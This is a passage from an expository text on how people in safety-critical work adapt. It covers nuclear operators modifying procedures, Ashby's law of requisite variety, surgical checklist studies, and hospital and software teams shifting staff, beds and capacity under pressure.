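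Without an independent measure of effort, the account can explain any result. Steady performance could mean that the person tried harder, and falling performance could mean that they lowered the goal or ran out of effort. The pilots' second task is one such measure, and heart rate and other physical signs are another. An earlier model by Hancock and Warm, which the National Research Council's *Tactical Display for Soldiers* (1997) describes, is a little more specific, because it sets ranges within which people can adapt to stress and predicts that performance will fail progressively outside them.

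Hockey would see the controller's switch to standard routes, a simpler method, as one of the hidden harms of strain, while Sperandio would see it as how a competent controller keeps strain from building up. Both descriptions fit, and which matters more depends on whether the variables she has stopped considering are important that day.

### Reshaping what there is to notice

Operators in nuclear control rooms also change their displays. Roth, in *Finishing the Interface Design*, describes a common assumption that normal operation is uneventful, so monitoring it resembles a vigilance task, in which someone watches a quiet display for a rare signal. Mumaw, Roth, Vicente and Burns (2000), in *There is more to monitoring a nuclear power plant than meets the eye*, checked this assumption by observing operators in two plants with different control room interfaces.

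They found that alarms and readings changed all the time for harmless reasons, such as maintenance or tests, and that the hard part was picking out the changes worth pursuing. Operators altered the control room to make this easier. They suppressed meaningless changes, made important readings stand out, and created signals that the designers had not provided. An operator filling a tank could temporarily reset an alarm to sound at the level he wanted, then do something else in the meantime. Another could leave the door of a chart recorder open as a reminder to watch it.

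In terms of the loop, these operators were building their expectations into the equipment so that they had to notice less themselves. The difficulties and strategies were strongly consistent across the two plants, which suggests that they come from the work itself rather than from one bad interface. However, two plants is a small sample, and the study didn't measure whether the altered control rooms were safer. They could be less safe, because a colleague who takes over the shift without knowing about the reset alarm may mistake it for a fault.

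Arranging displays also takes attention. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission studied this secondary work, which includes finding information and configuring screens, through published research, expert discussions, site visits and simulator trials. Operators did worse on their main task when the secondary work distracted them. When they were very busy, they tended to skip the secondary work and could miss information they needed. Operators should therefore set up reminders before a busy period, which again requires them to expect one.

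### What requisite variety does and does not imply

People who want to keep humans in control of complex systems often appeal to a law that W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics, formulated in the 1950s. He called it the law of requisite variety. Variety here is the number of different states something can take, usually on a logarithmic scale, so that two states make one bit and sixteen make four. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* states it as

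V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

V(D) is the variety of the disturbances, V(R) is the variety of the regulator's responses, and K is the variety that passive buffers absorb. V(E) is the variety left in the essential variables, which the regulator is trying to hold steady. Suppose there are sixteen kinds of disturbance, the regulator has four responses, and there is no buffer. Then V(D) is 4 bits and V(R) is 2 bits, so V(E) is at least 4 − 2 = 2 bits, and at least four different outcomes remain however well the regulator chooses. This assumes that the same response to two different disturbances gives two different results.

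This supports keeping people involved wherever planners can't list the disturbances in advance, because people can improvise responses. But the law applies to any regulator, so it would support using a machine instead if the machine had more suitable responses than a person.

A regulator needs enough responses, but it also has to pick the right one. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Law of Requisite Variety* gives a second reading of the law, in which the information available limits how much appropriate selection is possible. A supervisor with a full set of controls but a poor view of the process may choose little better than at random.

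A person also adds little variety just by being present. Someone who can only approve or refuse what an automatic system proposes has two responses, or one bit. With only two responses, the sixteen disturbances still lead to at least eight outcomes. The assumption behind this calculation fails for a process that is safe whenever it stops, because one response then deals with many disturbances. A stop button may be enough for a conveyor belt, but a surgical team can't stop halfway through a heart operation.

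By the same inequality, a system needs less adaptability when V(D) is lower or K is higher. Sperandio's controllers lowered V(D) by making aircraft fly at similar speeds, and a hospital raises K by keeping spare beds. *Variety, constraint, and the law of requisite variety* (Ashby, 1968) describes how constraint reduces variety. Real disturbances tend to come in regular combinations, so a regulator that knows the patterns needs fewer responses than it would if every combination could occur.

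Outside simple cases, nobody can count all the disturbances a system faces. A hospital, for example, has no agreed list of them. Berrisford (2019), in *Ashby's law of requisite variety*, calls applications of the law to human institutions "more art than science". The law is most useful for finding arrangements that can't work, such as making a supervisor responsible for many kinds of failure with only one or two ways to respond.

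## How written procedures are changed in use

Whoever writes a procedure pictures a situation and works out the steps in advance, so that nobody has to do it under pressure. The procedure works to the extent that the writer pictured the situation correctly. Nuclear operators have some of the most detailed procedures of any workers, yet researchers who watch them find that they keep changing the steps.

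### What the author of a procedure can't know

Rasmussen pointed out that an author often designs a rule for one task in isolation, while the person using it has several tasks to do. The other tasks compete for time and attention, which limits how the person can carry out the steps in ways the author could not have known. Rasmussen concluded that in practice people never follow rules to the letter. He noted that even in nuclear power, studies by Fujita (1991) and by Vicente and colleagues (1995) had found operators modifying their instructions. He considered these departures quite rational, given the operators' workload and timing.

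Two procedures can also make sense individually but be impossible to follow together. For *Safety implications of cultural and cognitive issues in nuclear power plant operation*, Carvalho, dos Santos and Vidal (2006) observed five crews from one plant for 40 hours, 16 of them in a simulator. During a shutdown, the work plan scheduled technicians to start testing instruments as soon as the reactor stopped at 23:30. But the test procedure required a cold reactor, and cooling takes at least six hours. Different groups of specialists had written the plant's documents at different times, and the shift supervisor had to reconcile them.

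In other workplaces, the designers had a different purpose from the people doing the work. Germany's public employment agency built its computer system to document and control cases, but its consultants have to use it while talking to unemployed clients whose trust they need. Dolata, Schenk and colleagues (2020), in *When the System does not Fit*, found that consultants departed from the prescribed use, sometimes just by turning the monitor. The consultants told the researchers they did so because of values such as transparency and respect for the client.

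Rule writers can't solve this by adding detail. In *Safety regulation*, Hale, Borys and Adams sort rules into goals, such as driving safely; process rules, such as assessing the risks before starting a new task; and action rules, such as wearing an approved hard hat on a construction site. Action rules are the easiest to check, but they also have the most exceptions. Even the hard hat rule doesn't specify whether visitors must wear one or whether the site includes the office. Rule writers tend to add more rules to cover the exceptions, usually after an accident, which makes the rule book longer and harder to search.

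### What a work-to-rule shows

Output falls during a work-to-rule. Dekker (2003), in *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail*, takes this as a sign that people cannot always follow all the rules and still get the job done.

Strikers who work to rule want to cause disruption, so where a rule allows a quick reading and a slow one, they choose the slow one. Since the quick reading would also comply with the rule, the slowdown makes normal work seem to require more rule-breaking than it does.

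Some work-to-rule actions hardly involve procedures. Perkbox's *Getting to grips with work-to-rule action* describes a dispute in 2012 and 2013 in which teaching unions in England and Wales advised members not to answer emails outside working hours, cover for absent colleagues or run extracurricular activities. The dispute showed how much schools relied on teachers' goodwill, rather than any fault in written instructions.

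A work-to-rule also stops every departure from written procedure at once, so it can't show which departures were necessary and which were just convenient. Researchers can only learn this by watching people make individual changes.

### What operators change

The most detailed evidence comes from simulators. Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994), in *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*, analysed 38 runs by crews from two nuclear plants. Crews must follow written procedures step by step in an emergency. The researchers wanted to know whether crews still needed to work out for themselves what was happening, so they chose emergencies that would be hard to understand. The results therefore show what crews do when a procedure falls short, but can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

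In one of these emergencies, crews lost the water supply that carries heat away from the reactor. They restored it by another route, which involved opening certain valves. They then had to return to an earlier procedure that included a step to close those valves. All eight crews that got this far skipped the step, most of them without discussion. The procedure writers had foreseen this kind of problem and warned in their user guide that operators would need judgement to avoid undoing a critical action.

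People also change the order of steps. The supervisor at the plant Carvalho and colleagues studied let the technicians start their tests before the reactor had cooled. Alarms sounded, the automatic system began blocking important equipment, and the reactor operator couldn't tell whether the stoppages came from the tests or from a real fault. The supervisor stopped the tests at 2 a.m., restarted them at 4 and stopped them again at 5:15. He said afterwards that he should not have authorised them, and that he had accepted the challenge because the shutdown was so short.

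Another crew at the same plant skipped a precaution they judged unnecessary. The procedure for a leak test required them to disconnect a pump electrically, but they had already switched it off and locked its outlet valve closed. Disconnecting it would also have meant repeating an eight-hour pump test from the day before. They spent about 20 minutes discussing the purpose of the requirement and checking the engineering diagrams, then decided that the locked valve was enough protection.

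Substitution keeps the aim of a step but changes the means. When operators switched off two coolant pumps during the shutdown, the pressure rose slightly above an automatic limit, and the system blocked one of the circuits that were cooling the reactor. They considered opening a circuit breaker to defeat the block, but one of them remembered a method from an earlier shutdown. They used a spray to lower the pressure by about 2 bar, which brought the circuit back within the limit. Aircraft mechanics also make substitutions, because they may lack the right tools or parts for an aircraft that has to leave within half an hour. Dekker reports that they keep unofficial notes of methods that work. Nurses make a similar substitution when they scan a spare copy of a patient's barcode instead of the wristband.

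Sometimes a procedure needs an extra check. In a simulated accident, a crew followed an emergency procedure and set the pressure to 80 bar. The instructor interrupted and told them to look at a graph of pressure against temperature before this step, although the procedure didn't require it. The operators saw the problem immediately, but replied in strong language that they would be in trouble if they didn't follow the procedure.

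Extra checks take time. In another emergency that Roth and colleagues studied, crews used diagrams and alarm printouts to find a leak that the procedures did not fully cover. They also had to work quickly through the official steps to reach the instructions for cooling the plant. Doing both was one of the hardest parts of the exercise.

Carvalho and colleagues argue that most such changes are "ad hoc reconfigurations" rather than violations, and that violations endanger safety only when the crew misunderstands the situation. This is plausible, but it is hard to tell from their cases whether a crew understood the situation or was lucky. For example, one crew raised the reactor's power by 5% to see whether an oscillating signal would settle, after a technician suggested it by phone. The change worked, but that doesn't show the crew had good reason to expect it to.

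### Two views of what a rule is for

Dekker contrasts two models of procedures, which the table calls the rule-following view and the resource view.

| Question | Rule-following view | Resource view |
|---|---|---|
| What is a procedure? | The best thought-out and so the safest way to do the job | An aid to action that can't cover every circumstance |
| What does using it take? | Mostly simple if-then steps | Skill and judgement |
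| Where does safety come from? | People following procedures | People judging when and how to adapt them |
| What should managers do? | Teach the procedures and enforce them | Find out why practice differs and train people to adapt |

Hale and Borys, in *Working to rule, or working safely?*, found much the same division in research from 1986 onwards. In one view, experts impose fixed rules from above and managers try to suppress violations. In the other, rules grow out of local practice, and competence consists largely of adapting them to varied conditions. French-speaking safety specialists draw a similar contrast between *sécurité réglée*, safety through design and compliance, and *sécurité gérée*, safety through the expertise of people on the front line. FonCSI, a French foundation for industrial safety, held a seminar on the tension between the two in 2022.

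A study that looks only at accidents can't show that deviating from procedures caused them. Dekker makes this objection to a study for an aircraft manufacturer, which seems to favour the rule-following view because it identified pilots' deviation from basic procedures as a primary factor in almost 100 accidents. He points out that people deviate about as often before safe outcomes. But research that includes ordinary work also gives some reason to doubt the resource view. *When good workers ignore the rules*, an occupational safety report, cites research by Helmreich and colleagues that found intentional non-compliance in nearly half of day-to-day operations, even in the most reliable organisations. Workers who deliberately broke a rule were also two to three times more likely to make unintentional errors. This makes it harder to treat deliberate departures as a sign of expertise, but it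 doesn't prove that breaking rules leads to mistakes, because poor procedures or time pressure could have caused both.

Dekker's best example for the resource view is the aircraft carrier. Researchers who studied carriers in the 1980s found that crews had written down little about how they handled new aircraft, yet the ships had a remarkable safety record. The crews still had rules, which they had developed through practice at sea and taught to one another. Hale, Borys and Adams would count such habits as rules too, since they argue that somebody always has to decide what to do at each moment. They say managers have to choose which decisions to make centrally and which to leave to the people facing the risk.

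The choice between fixed and general rules depends on the work. Hale and colleagues see a strong case for fixed action rules where people have little time to decide, or where many people need to predict one another's behaviour, as when drivers all keep to the same side of the road. Small firms often prefer fixed rules too, because they can't spare the time to interpret general ones. Professionals such as doctors and pilots are more likely to resent rules that outsiders have written, and they have more of the knowledge needed to adapt them.

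### Following too long and departing too soon

Practitioners who are following a procedure when something unexpected happens can fail in two ways. They can keep following steps that no longer fit, or depart from them without knowing enough about the situation. Dekker calls this a double bind because critics will blame them for inflexibility in the first case and disobedience in the second.

He illustrates it with a crash near Halifax, Nova Scotia, in 1998. The crew of a large passenger aircraft noticed a burning smell and then reported smoke in the cockpit. The co-pilot wanted to descend rapidly and dump fuel early so that the aircraft would be light enough to land. The captain told him not to descend too fast and insisted on working through the checklists for smoke and fire. The fire spread until the aircraft became uncontrollable, and all 229 people on board died.

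The case shows the choice clearly, but it doesn't show that adapting would have saved the crew. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada, whose findings came out after Dekker wrote his article, concluded that even if the crew had headed straight for Halifax, they could not have reached it before the fire made a safe landing impossible.

Roth and colleagues saw both failures in the simulated emergency in which crews restored the water supply. A later step required crews to start safety injection, which pumps extra water into the reactor's cooling system, if the pressure had fallen below a set value. The pressure was below that value for all seven crews that reached the step, but none of them started the injection at that point. Five were right not to, because the pressure had dropped mainly because of cooling they had started themselves. The other two also had a leaking valve and needed the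 injection. One started it later, when it noticed that the plant had met a different criterion. The other had not started it by the end of the run, although everyone in that crew except the supervising operator knew the scenario.

An eighth crew, which had no leak, had already started the injection because the water level met another written criterion. The injection was unnecessary and could have made the crew lose the water supply it had just restored.

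Managers who only demand more compliance, or only allow more freedom, trade one kind of failure for the other. Suppose a crew reaches a step in a procedure 1,000 times, and the step fits the situation 950 times. The table shows the number of mistakes under three hypothetical policies.

| Policy | Wrongly skips a step that fits | Wrongly follows a step that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Strong pressure to comply | 19 | 30 |
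| Freedom to adapt, no extra training | 95 | 10 |
| Freedom to adapt, with good training | 19 | 10 |

Under strong pressure to follow the procedure, the crew skips 2% of the steps that fit the situation and 40% of those that don't. With more freedom, it skips 10% of the steps that fit and 80% of those that don't. With both more freedom and training, it still skips 80% of the steps that don't fit but only 2% of those that do, because it has become better at telling them apart.

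Without training, the better policy depends on how much harm each mistake does and how often the step fits. If both mistakes do equal harm, strong pressure is better because it leads to 49 mistakes, while freedom leads to 105. If wrongly following a step does ten times as much harm as wrongly skipping it, freedom is better. If the step fits 999 times in 1,000, the same freedom adds about 80 wrong skips and prevents less than one case of wrongly following the step.

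Training is the best policy in this example only on the assumption that it works. Dekker recommends it but admits that how to teach people to adapt well "remains elusive". He reports one proposal that airlines decide in advance which tasks overloaded pilots should drop first, and train them to do so. Pilots drop tasks anyway, so this would mainly improve their choice of which ones.

### How a departure becomes the normal way

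A crew that changes a procedure for good reason one day may repeat the change after the reason has gone. Dekker describes several things that encourage this. Procedure writers often plan for the worst case, so on most days the rules seem excessive. Managers can measure punctuality much more easily than the safety people have given up to achieve it. Each success also shifts the accepted limit, as Cook and Rasmussen described. Eventually, newcomers learn the altered version as the way to do the job.

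In *Violations and migrations in health care* (2006), René Amalberti, a French physician and safety researcher, and his colleagues applied Rasmussen's gradients to hospitals. These gradients move people outside the safe way of working set by rules, equipment and training. The new practice persists because it brings benefits and because colleagues and managers tolerate it. Amalberti and his colleagues call this stage "borderline tolerated conditions of use". Everyone knows the practice breaks a rule but treats it as normal. The risk becomes serious when a few individuals then go beyond what even their colleagues would accept.

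In an invented example, two nurses on a ward must check certain drugs together. When the ward is busy, one nurse reads out the label while the other listens from the next bed, and the whole ward regards this as a proper check. One nurse has started signing for both people without asking anyone. On this account, managers should keep the tolerated practice from slipping further and act quickly when someone signs for a colleague, rather than spend most of their effort trying to stop every check done from the next bed.

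Letting colleagues decide which violations are tolerable is more realistic than a policy of no violations, which managers can't enforce and may not follow themselves. Hale and colleagues cite research that found managers just as likely to break rules as operators. But colleagues may misjudge what is tolerable. In *Catching them at it*, Iszatt-White (2007) studied rule violations among road maintenance crews and distinguished risks that even the best working practice can't remove from risks whose outcomes are known but underestimated. Hearing loss from noisy machinery is plausibly an underestimated risk, because a crew could work without ear protection for years and notice no harm. For risks like that, a practice being common is not evidence that it is safe.

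Hale, Borys and Adams propose that managers routinely watch how people use a rule and find out why they depart from it. Managers then either enforce the rule or work with the people who have to use it to redesign or scrap it. If an outside regulator has imposed the rule, the organisation can't change it, and people may comply only when an inspector is present.

### What surgical checklists add

The best-known case for standardisation comes from surgery. The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through aloud at three points: before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. For example, they confirm the patient's identity and the site of the operation, and later count the instruments and sponges. Such items apply to almost every operation and are easy to forget when people are busy, so letting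 teams skip them has little benefit. The checklist still leaves the surgeon free to decide how to operate.

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) reports results for surgical patients at eight hospitals in eight countries, 3,733 before the hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. Deaths in hospital fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. The study had no control group, so other improvements over the same period could have contributed. Staff also knew that researchers were measuring their work, which may have made them more careful.

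Results were weaker in Ontario, where the government required hospitals to report publicly on their use of checklists. Urbach and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared the three months before and after adoption at 101 hospitals, covering more than 200,000 operations. The adjusted risk of death was 0.71% before and 0.65% after, and that of complications was 3.86% before and 3.82% after. Neither difference was statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the odds of death ran from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase. The checklists may therefore have saved some lives, but an effect as large as the near-halving in the eight hospitals is unlikely.

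One explanation is that the two groups of hospitals introduced the checklist differently. The eight hospitals had local teams who trained staff and led the change, while many in Ontario were responding to a government requirement. The Ontario hospitals reported using the checklist in nearly all operations, but a team can tick every box without pausing to talk. The American surgeon Lucian Leape made this argument in an editorial published with the Ontario study. It is hard to test with Ontario's compliance reports, because they don't show how teams went through the items. Ontario's patients also already had a lower risk of death, which left less room for improvement, and three months may have been too short for teams to change their habits.

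Later studies suggest that the checklist helps when hospitals put effort into introducing it. Haugen and colleagues (2015) randomised the order in which surgical specialties at two Norwegian hospitals adopted it. This design accounts for other changes over time better than a simple before-and-after comparison. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, but this could have been due to chance.

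In South Carolina, 14 hospitals completed a programme that helped them adapt the surgical safety checklist to local practice and train their teams. Haynes and colleagues (2017) found that the death rate within 30 days of inpatient surgery fell from 3.38% to 2.84% at these hospitals between 2010 and 2013, while it rose from 3.50% to 3.71% at the state's other hospitals. The 14 hospitals chose to join the programme and completed it, so they may also have been better at improving care in other ways.

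## How first-line managers and teams move people, work and reserves

First-line managers adapt largely by moving people, tasks and spare capacity from one place to another. A charge nurse who sends a colleague to help next door changes the work of two wards, whereas a nuclear crew that skips a step in a procedure mostly changes its own work. Cook lists four kinds of adaptation that practitioners and first-line managers make: restructuring the system to shield its vulnerable parts, concentrating resources where they expect high demand, keeping ways to retreat or recover, and detecting change early enough to cut production back gently. He gives no examples, but studies of hospitals and a software company provide some.

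### How often a ward has to adjust

For *Understanding complex work using an extension of the resilience CARE model* (Sanford, Lavelle and colleagues, 2022), two researchers spent 88.5 hours watching routine work in a large London teaching hospital. They covered two surgical wards, a ward for older adults, a critical care unit and an acute assessment unit, which takes patients from the emergency department. The team found 365 mismatches between demand and the capacity to meet it, about one every 15 minutes, and sorted them into six types.

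| Type of mismatch | Example from the wards |
|---|---|
| Equipment | The ward has too few computers |
| Staffing | Someone calls in sick and leaves the ward short |
| Communication | Nobody tells a medical team that its consultant has moved to another team |
| Space | A team has to hold its meeting in a corridor |
| Process | A patient is well enough to leave but unsafe at home alone, and doesn't qualify for more home care |
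| Workflow | A colleague's question interrupts a nurse who is caring for a patient |

The researchers could link 212 of the mismatches (58%) to at least one adaptation. In the other 153, staff may have waited, done without, or adapted where the observers couldn't see them.

The adaptations fell into three groups. People changed the process, meaning who did a task, how they did it or when. They redistributed staff or equipment, for example by borrowing a blood glucose meter from the next ward. They also took on work that wasn't their responsibility, as when a ward manager handed out meals. Changing how a task was done was the most common response overall. Taking on extra work came second and was the most common response to a shortage of staff.

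Team leaders usually tried to move resources first. They asked for temporary staff or went to neighbouring wards to plead for a nurse. When these requests failed, people changed their own work. One nurse had nobody to relieve her for lunch because the ward was busy. The nurse in charge suggested that she leave a healthcare assistant on the ward and eat in the discharge lounge next door, where the assistant could easily reach her. The researchers' notes record this as a change in how she took her break. Counts of successful moves therefore understate how often managers try to move people.

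These figures come from one hospital and depend on how the researchers coded their notes. Two of them independently coded a quarter of the notes. After discussing their disagreements and amending the codes, they agreed on more than 92% of the mismatches and adaptations. The researchers counted a change as an adaptation only if it responded to excess demand. This excludes changes that people make for their own benefit, like those of the bank clerks who wanted free time.

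### What a manager can change

*A First-line management team's strategies for sustaining resilience* (Hybinette, Pukk Härenstam and Ekstedt, 2021) provides the closest look at managers themselves. It covers a Swedish newborn intensive care unit with about 70 cots across wards in three hospitals. A researcher spent about 100 hours there and shadowed four clinical coordinators through their shifts. He was a newborn intensive care nurse who had worked in the unit, which helped him follow what was going on but may also have made him more sympathetic to his former colleagues.

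The coordinators, all experienced nurses, drew up rosters, planned admissions and discharges, and helped with patients when necessary. Each worked with a head nurse responsible for working conditions and quality of care, and a senior doctor responsible for medical quality and patient flow. Another senior doctor could move babies between hospitals.

A coordinator's adaptations differ from a bedside nurse's in three ways. She looks further ahead, preparing for the next shift and the next admission while the nurse deals with the babies in front of her. She controls staffing, so she can change how many people do a task as well as how they do it. And most of the consequences fall on other people. One morning, a team was putting a breathing tube into a baby born at 22 weeks. No head nurse had arrived yet, so the coordinator decided by herself that a single nurse would cover the room where staff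 stabilise babies after birth. "The doctors there have to work a little harder now," she said.

Control tower supervisors have similar power over staffing. On the evening of the mid-air collision near Washington in January 2025, one controller was working two positions that the tower had combined.

A manager may not know how much strain a decision causes, because other people bear it. A nurse who skips her break knows that she is tired, but a coordinator who leaves a colleague to work alone finds out how hard the shift was only if she goes to look or someone tells her.

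### Shielding the parts that are easiest to harm

One day the newborn unit was full when staff learned that a baby needing urgent eye surgery was about to arrive. After surgery, the baby would normally have gone to a cot on the ward, with a nursing team. Instead, the managers arranged for the emergency transport team to care for the baby in the operating room until the baby could travel back to its own hospital. The ward's other patients and their nurses could carry on as before.

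The managers needed to know how many cots and nurses were free, when the baby would arrive and whether the transport team was available. The main drawback was that nobody else could use the team in the meantime. In another conversation, the senior doctor described a sister hospital that had 20 babies and no staff for a temporary room it had opened. He couldn't lend the hospital the transport team or send babies to other counties, because the team was already on its way to another city. Several managers come to rely on the team at once because it can protect the ward so flexibly.

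Managers also tried to shield bedside teams from changes of plan. If priorities changed several times in an hour, the managers settled them among themselves and told each team only what it had to do. This lets nurses concentrate, but they may not know why a colleague has been moved or how close the unit is to running out of staff.

### Putting people where the demand will be

With the ward full and the surgical patient on the way, the coordinator asked a nurse whether twins who were showing signs of infection could share a cot. The nurse replied that one of them was only just managing without an incubator, but the coordinator had no staff to open another room. They put the twins together, so one nurse cared for three babies instead of the usual two, and a room with staff for four babies could temporarily take five. The ward gained room for an emergency, but the nurse had less attention for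 each baby, and the twins were less comfortable and perhaps less safe.

The coordinator could not have made this decision from her computer. The national occupancy chart classed babies only as needing more or less intensive care, so it couldn't show that one twin was close to needing an incubator. Staffing records could also be misleading. On one shift, the roster counted a nurse who was still returning gradually to work after sick leave, so staffing looked normal until the night nurse reported a shortage. As the pressure rose, managers relied less on computer lists and more on handwritten notes and conversations with people nearby.

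In software, engineers who understand the whole system are often the scarce resource. *Building and revising adaptive capacity sharing for technical incident response* (Cook and Long, 2021) describes how one company shared such engineers between teams. Each development team had its own engineer on call for faults in its part of the service, but this broke down when several complicated incidents overlapped. Eight experienced engineers and engineering managers from different teams then volunteered to take turns, a week at a time, helping with the worst incidents anywhere in the company.

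*On adaptive capacity in incident response* (Cook and Allspaw, with Long, 2021), a magazine article that summarises and expands on the study, reports that engineers resolved some incidents faster and felt less anxious about severe ones. Serious incidents had previously drawn in many senior engineers, who could now keep working because they knew one of the group was on call. The article gives no figures for these benefits.

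The help took capacity from the volunteers' own teams. Each volunteer planned lighter work for the on-call week, but the team's overall workload stayed the same. The volunteers had expected to join incidents only occasionally, but they usually followed all of them so that they could step in quickly. If an engineer on a team of five does nothing else for one week in eight, the team loses 2.5% of its capacity (one eighth of one fifth).

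Members gradually left the group, though the load sounds manageable. With four volunteers instead of eight, each would be on call one week in four, which would take up 5% of the capacity of a team of five. The company still commits one engineer's full time each week, but that time comes from fewer teams. Each departure also makes staying less attractive to the remaining members.

The company responded by recruiting and training new members, paying them more, counting the work towards promotion and limiting how long anyone served. It also excused members from on-call duty in their own teams, which presumably left their teammates with more of it.

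Cook and Long suggest that resilient systems are marked by the ability of units to borrow capacity from one another. However, borrowing works best when the units are busy at different times. Cook and Allspaw say that the company's arrangement suits incidents that are neither too rare nor too frequent, last minutes or hours, and vary in severity. During a winter flu epidemic, all the wards in a hospital may be short of nurses for weeks, so ward managers cannot borrow nurses from one another.

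### Keeping a way to retreat

A full intensive care unit can take another patient if one of its current patients can safely leave. Cook studied a unit where staff called such patients "bumpable". His account, "Being Bumpable", is a chapter in *Joint Cognitive Systems: Patterns in Cognitive Systems Engineering* (2006), by David Woods and Erik Hollnagel. The person who assigned the beds, known as the bedmeister, tracked them in a bed book.

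Suppose two units each have ten patients in ten beds, and two patients in one unit are bumpable while none in the other are. The first unit can take two emergencies and the second can't take any, though an occupancy report would show both as full. Only people who know the patients can tell the difference, and the number of bumpable patients may change within hours as patients improve or deteriorate.

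A patient who leaves intensive care too early may deteriorate and have to come back, which staff call a bounceback. In *Discovery as Functional Synthesis*, Woods and Hollnagel identify bouncebacks and bed shortages as two of the problems that intensive care units adapt to. Moving patients out sooner eases the shortage but makes bouncebacks more likely, and a returning patient's bed may already be taken.

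Some hospitals routinely look for patients who could be moved. Washington University in St. Louis instructs the charge nurse and the fellow, a doctor in specialist training, to meet before and after ward rounds to decide which intensive care patients can move, in what order and where to. Staff also post each patient's expected transfer date on the door, so they have already thought about who could leave when an emergency arrives.

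VUMC's *VUH ICU High-Census Plan* (2013), written for Vanderbilt University Hospital in Tennessee, lists several options for patients who are ready to leave intensive care when the beds they were meant to move to are all taken. Staff can find them an ordinary ward bed, help them go home, or move them to a different intensive care unit until a ward bed is free. If they move to another unit, doctors from the ward team look after them while the second unit's nurses provide bedside care. This frees a bed in the first unit, but the second unit has to work with doctors based elsewhere.

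Cook and Rasmussen point out that bumping also raises the average workload in the unit that does it, because sicker patients replace the least sick ones. In an invented example, six patients in a ten-bed unit each need 20 hours of nursing a day and the other four each need 10, which makes 160 hours. If two patients who need 20 hours replace two who need 10, the total rises to 180, which is 12.5% more work for the same number of patients. The unit then has only two patients who might be movable next time, instead of four.

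### Cutting back before a crisis forces it

A team can only cut back gently if someone notices trouble while there are still choices. One newborn unit coordinator began her shift by walking round the ward and asking nurses and doctors whether everything was all right, before looking at the occupancy lists and the roster. Nemeth (2009) describes a similar role in an emergency department. As the load increased, one key person noticed the system deteriorating and began to adapt before rising demand forced the whole department to.

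At the software company, engineers handling an incident often called the support engineer late or not at all. Some were too absorbed in the problem to think of it, and others were too confident that they could solve it alone. Coordinating with others can also overload responders who are already busy, according to an article in ACM Queue. A member of the support group therefore wrote a program that paged the support engineer automatically if an incident lasted too long or was severe enough. Duration and declared severity were enough to justify bringing in another person, so the program didn't need to understand the incident.

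Early warning is less useful when managers can't reduce demand. The head nurse at the newborn unit could say that she had no staff for more patients, but as she pointed out, babies are born anyway. The managers could still send mothers with high-risk pregnancies to other hospitals, but only before the birth. Doing so moves the work to another unit and may take mothers away from their families.

Home care has more room to cut back, because some visits can wait. Cook and Mirjam Ekstedt, who worked on the newborn unit study, also wrote about home-care managers during a snowstorm in Stockholm in December 2012. Snow reduces a home-care service's capacity even if every nurse turns up, because the nurses spend longer driving. Suppose a nurse normally makes eight half-hour visits a day, with a 15-minute drive to each, which takes six hours. If snow stretches each drive to 45 minutes, she can finish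 only four visits in the same six hours.

A manager who acts on the forecast can choose the four patients who most need a visit, give the others notice, and swap patients between nurses to shorten the drives. If she waits until the nurses are stuck in the snow, the patients last on the list will miss out. Either way, four patients go without a visit and relatives may have to fill in, but if she acts early, those four are the patients who can best manage.

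Managers can also become less able to spot trouble when they help deal with it. When the newborn unit was under the most pressure, its managers dropped managerial tasks to work with patients. They then found it harder to meet other managers and keep up with the rest of the ward, so they made decisions with a narrower view. The extra help may be worth this for half an hour, but if every manager is with patients, nobody is watching for the next admission.

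### When several levels adjust at once

Each of these moves depends on other managers. The bedmeister can bump a patient only if a ward has a free bed, and the ward may have one only if its manager has arranged a discharge. Miller and Xiao (2006) examined how surgical unit staff at a trauma centre adapted to high demand and overcrowding in *Multi-level strategies to achieve resilience for an organisation operating at capacity*. As their title suggests, an organisation at capacity needs strategies at more than one level, because a manager at one level can use up the spare capacity another was relying on.

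Cook and Rasmussen describe how this happens in a crowded hospital. A nurse who wants more staff for her unit can overstate how sick its patients are. A unit can delay an admission by claiming staff are still cleaning the bed. A doctor can save an intensive care bed for a surgical patient by keeping its current patient, who is ready to leave, there until the planned operation is over. This stops the bed from going to someone else's emergency patient.

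The bank employee who misreported the expected workload to even out the clerks' days was doing much the same. In the hospital, though, each hidden bed makes the shortage worse for other units and gives them a reason to hide their own. Senior managers can no longer trust the figures, so they start asking about individual patients and deciding on single beds. This puts more pressure on the units, and once the hospital has no spare beds, a delay on one ward can stop work on another.

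One solution to bed hoarding is to take beds out of the units' control. *Enhancing patient care quality and safety under the hospital-wide "One Bed" model* describes a system that the Sir Run Run Shaw Hospital in China introduced in 1994. Under this system, a patient can go to a free bed in any department. This improves the use of beds and should make hoarding harder. But a patient may end up on a ward that specialises in something else, where nurses have less experience of the patient's disease and information is more likely to get lost.

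Neither hospital field study measured how these moves affected patients, so it is still unclear whether they do more good than harm overall. Hybinette and colleagues argue that nobody can determine, even in retrospect, whether coordination was good or bad for the system as a whole, but that seems too pessimistic. They recommend reviewing whether managers met their short-term goals while preserving long-term ones, such as teaching parents to care for their baby at home and letting new staff learn from experienced colleagues. A unit could record how often it cancels such teaching to free a nurse, and how many bumped patients come back. It could then compare months when managers often moved people with months when they rarely had to, taking into account how busy the unit was.

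## How practitioners fit new machines into their work

First-line managers can move nurses and beds during a shift, but they usually can't replace a machine that fits the work poorly. The people who use the machine have to make it fit. They start by finding out what the designers misunderstood about the job.

### A new monitor for heart surgery

For *Adapting to new technology in the operating room* (1996), Cook and Woods watched physicians learn to use a new computerised patient monitor during 22 heart and chest operations. Most of the operations used a bypass machine, which temporarily does the work of the heart and lungs. The researchers used process tracing, which takes a detailed record of what people see and do and reconstructs how they reason.

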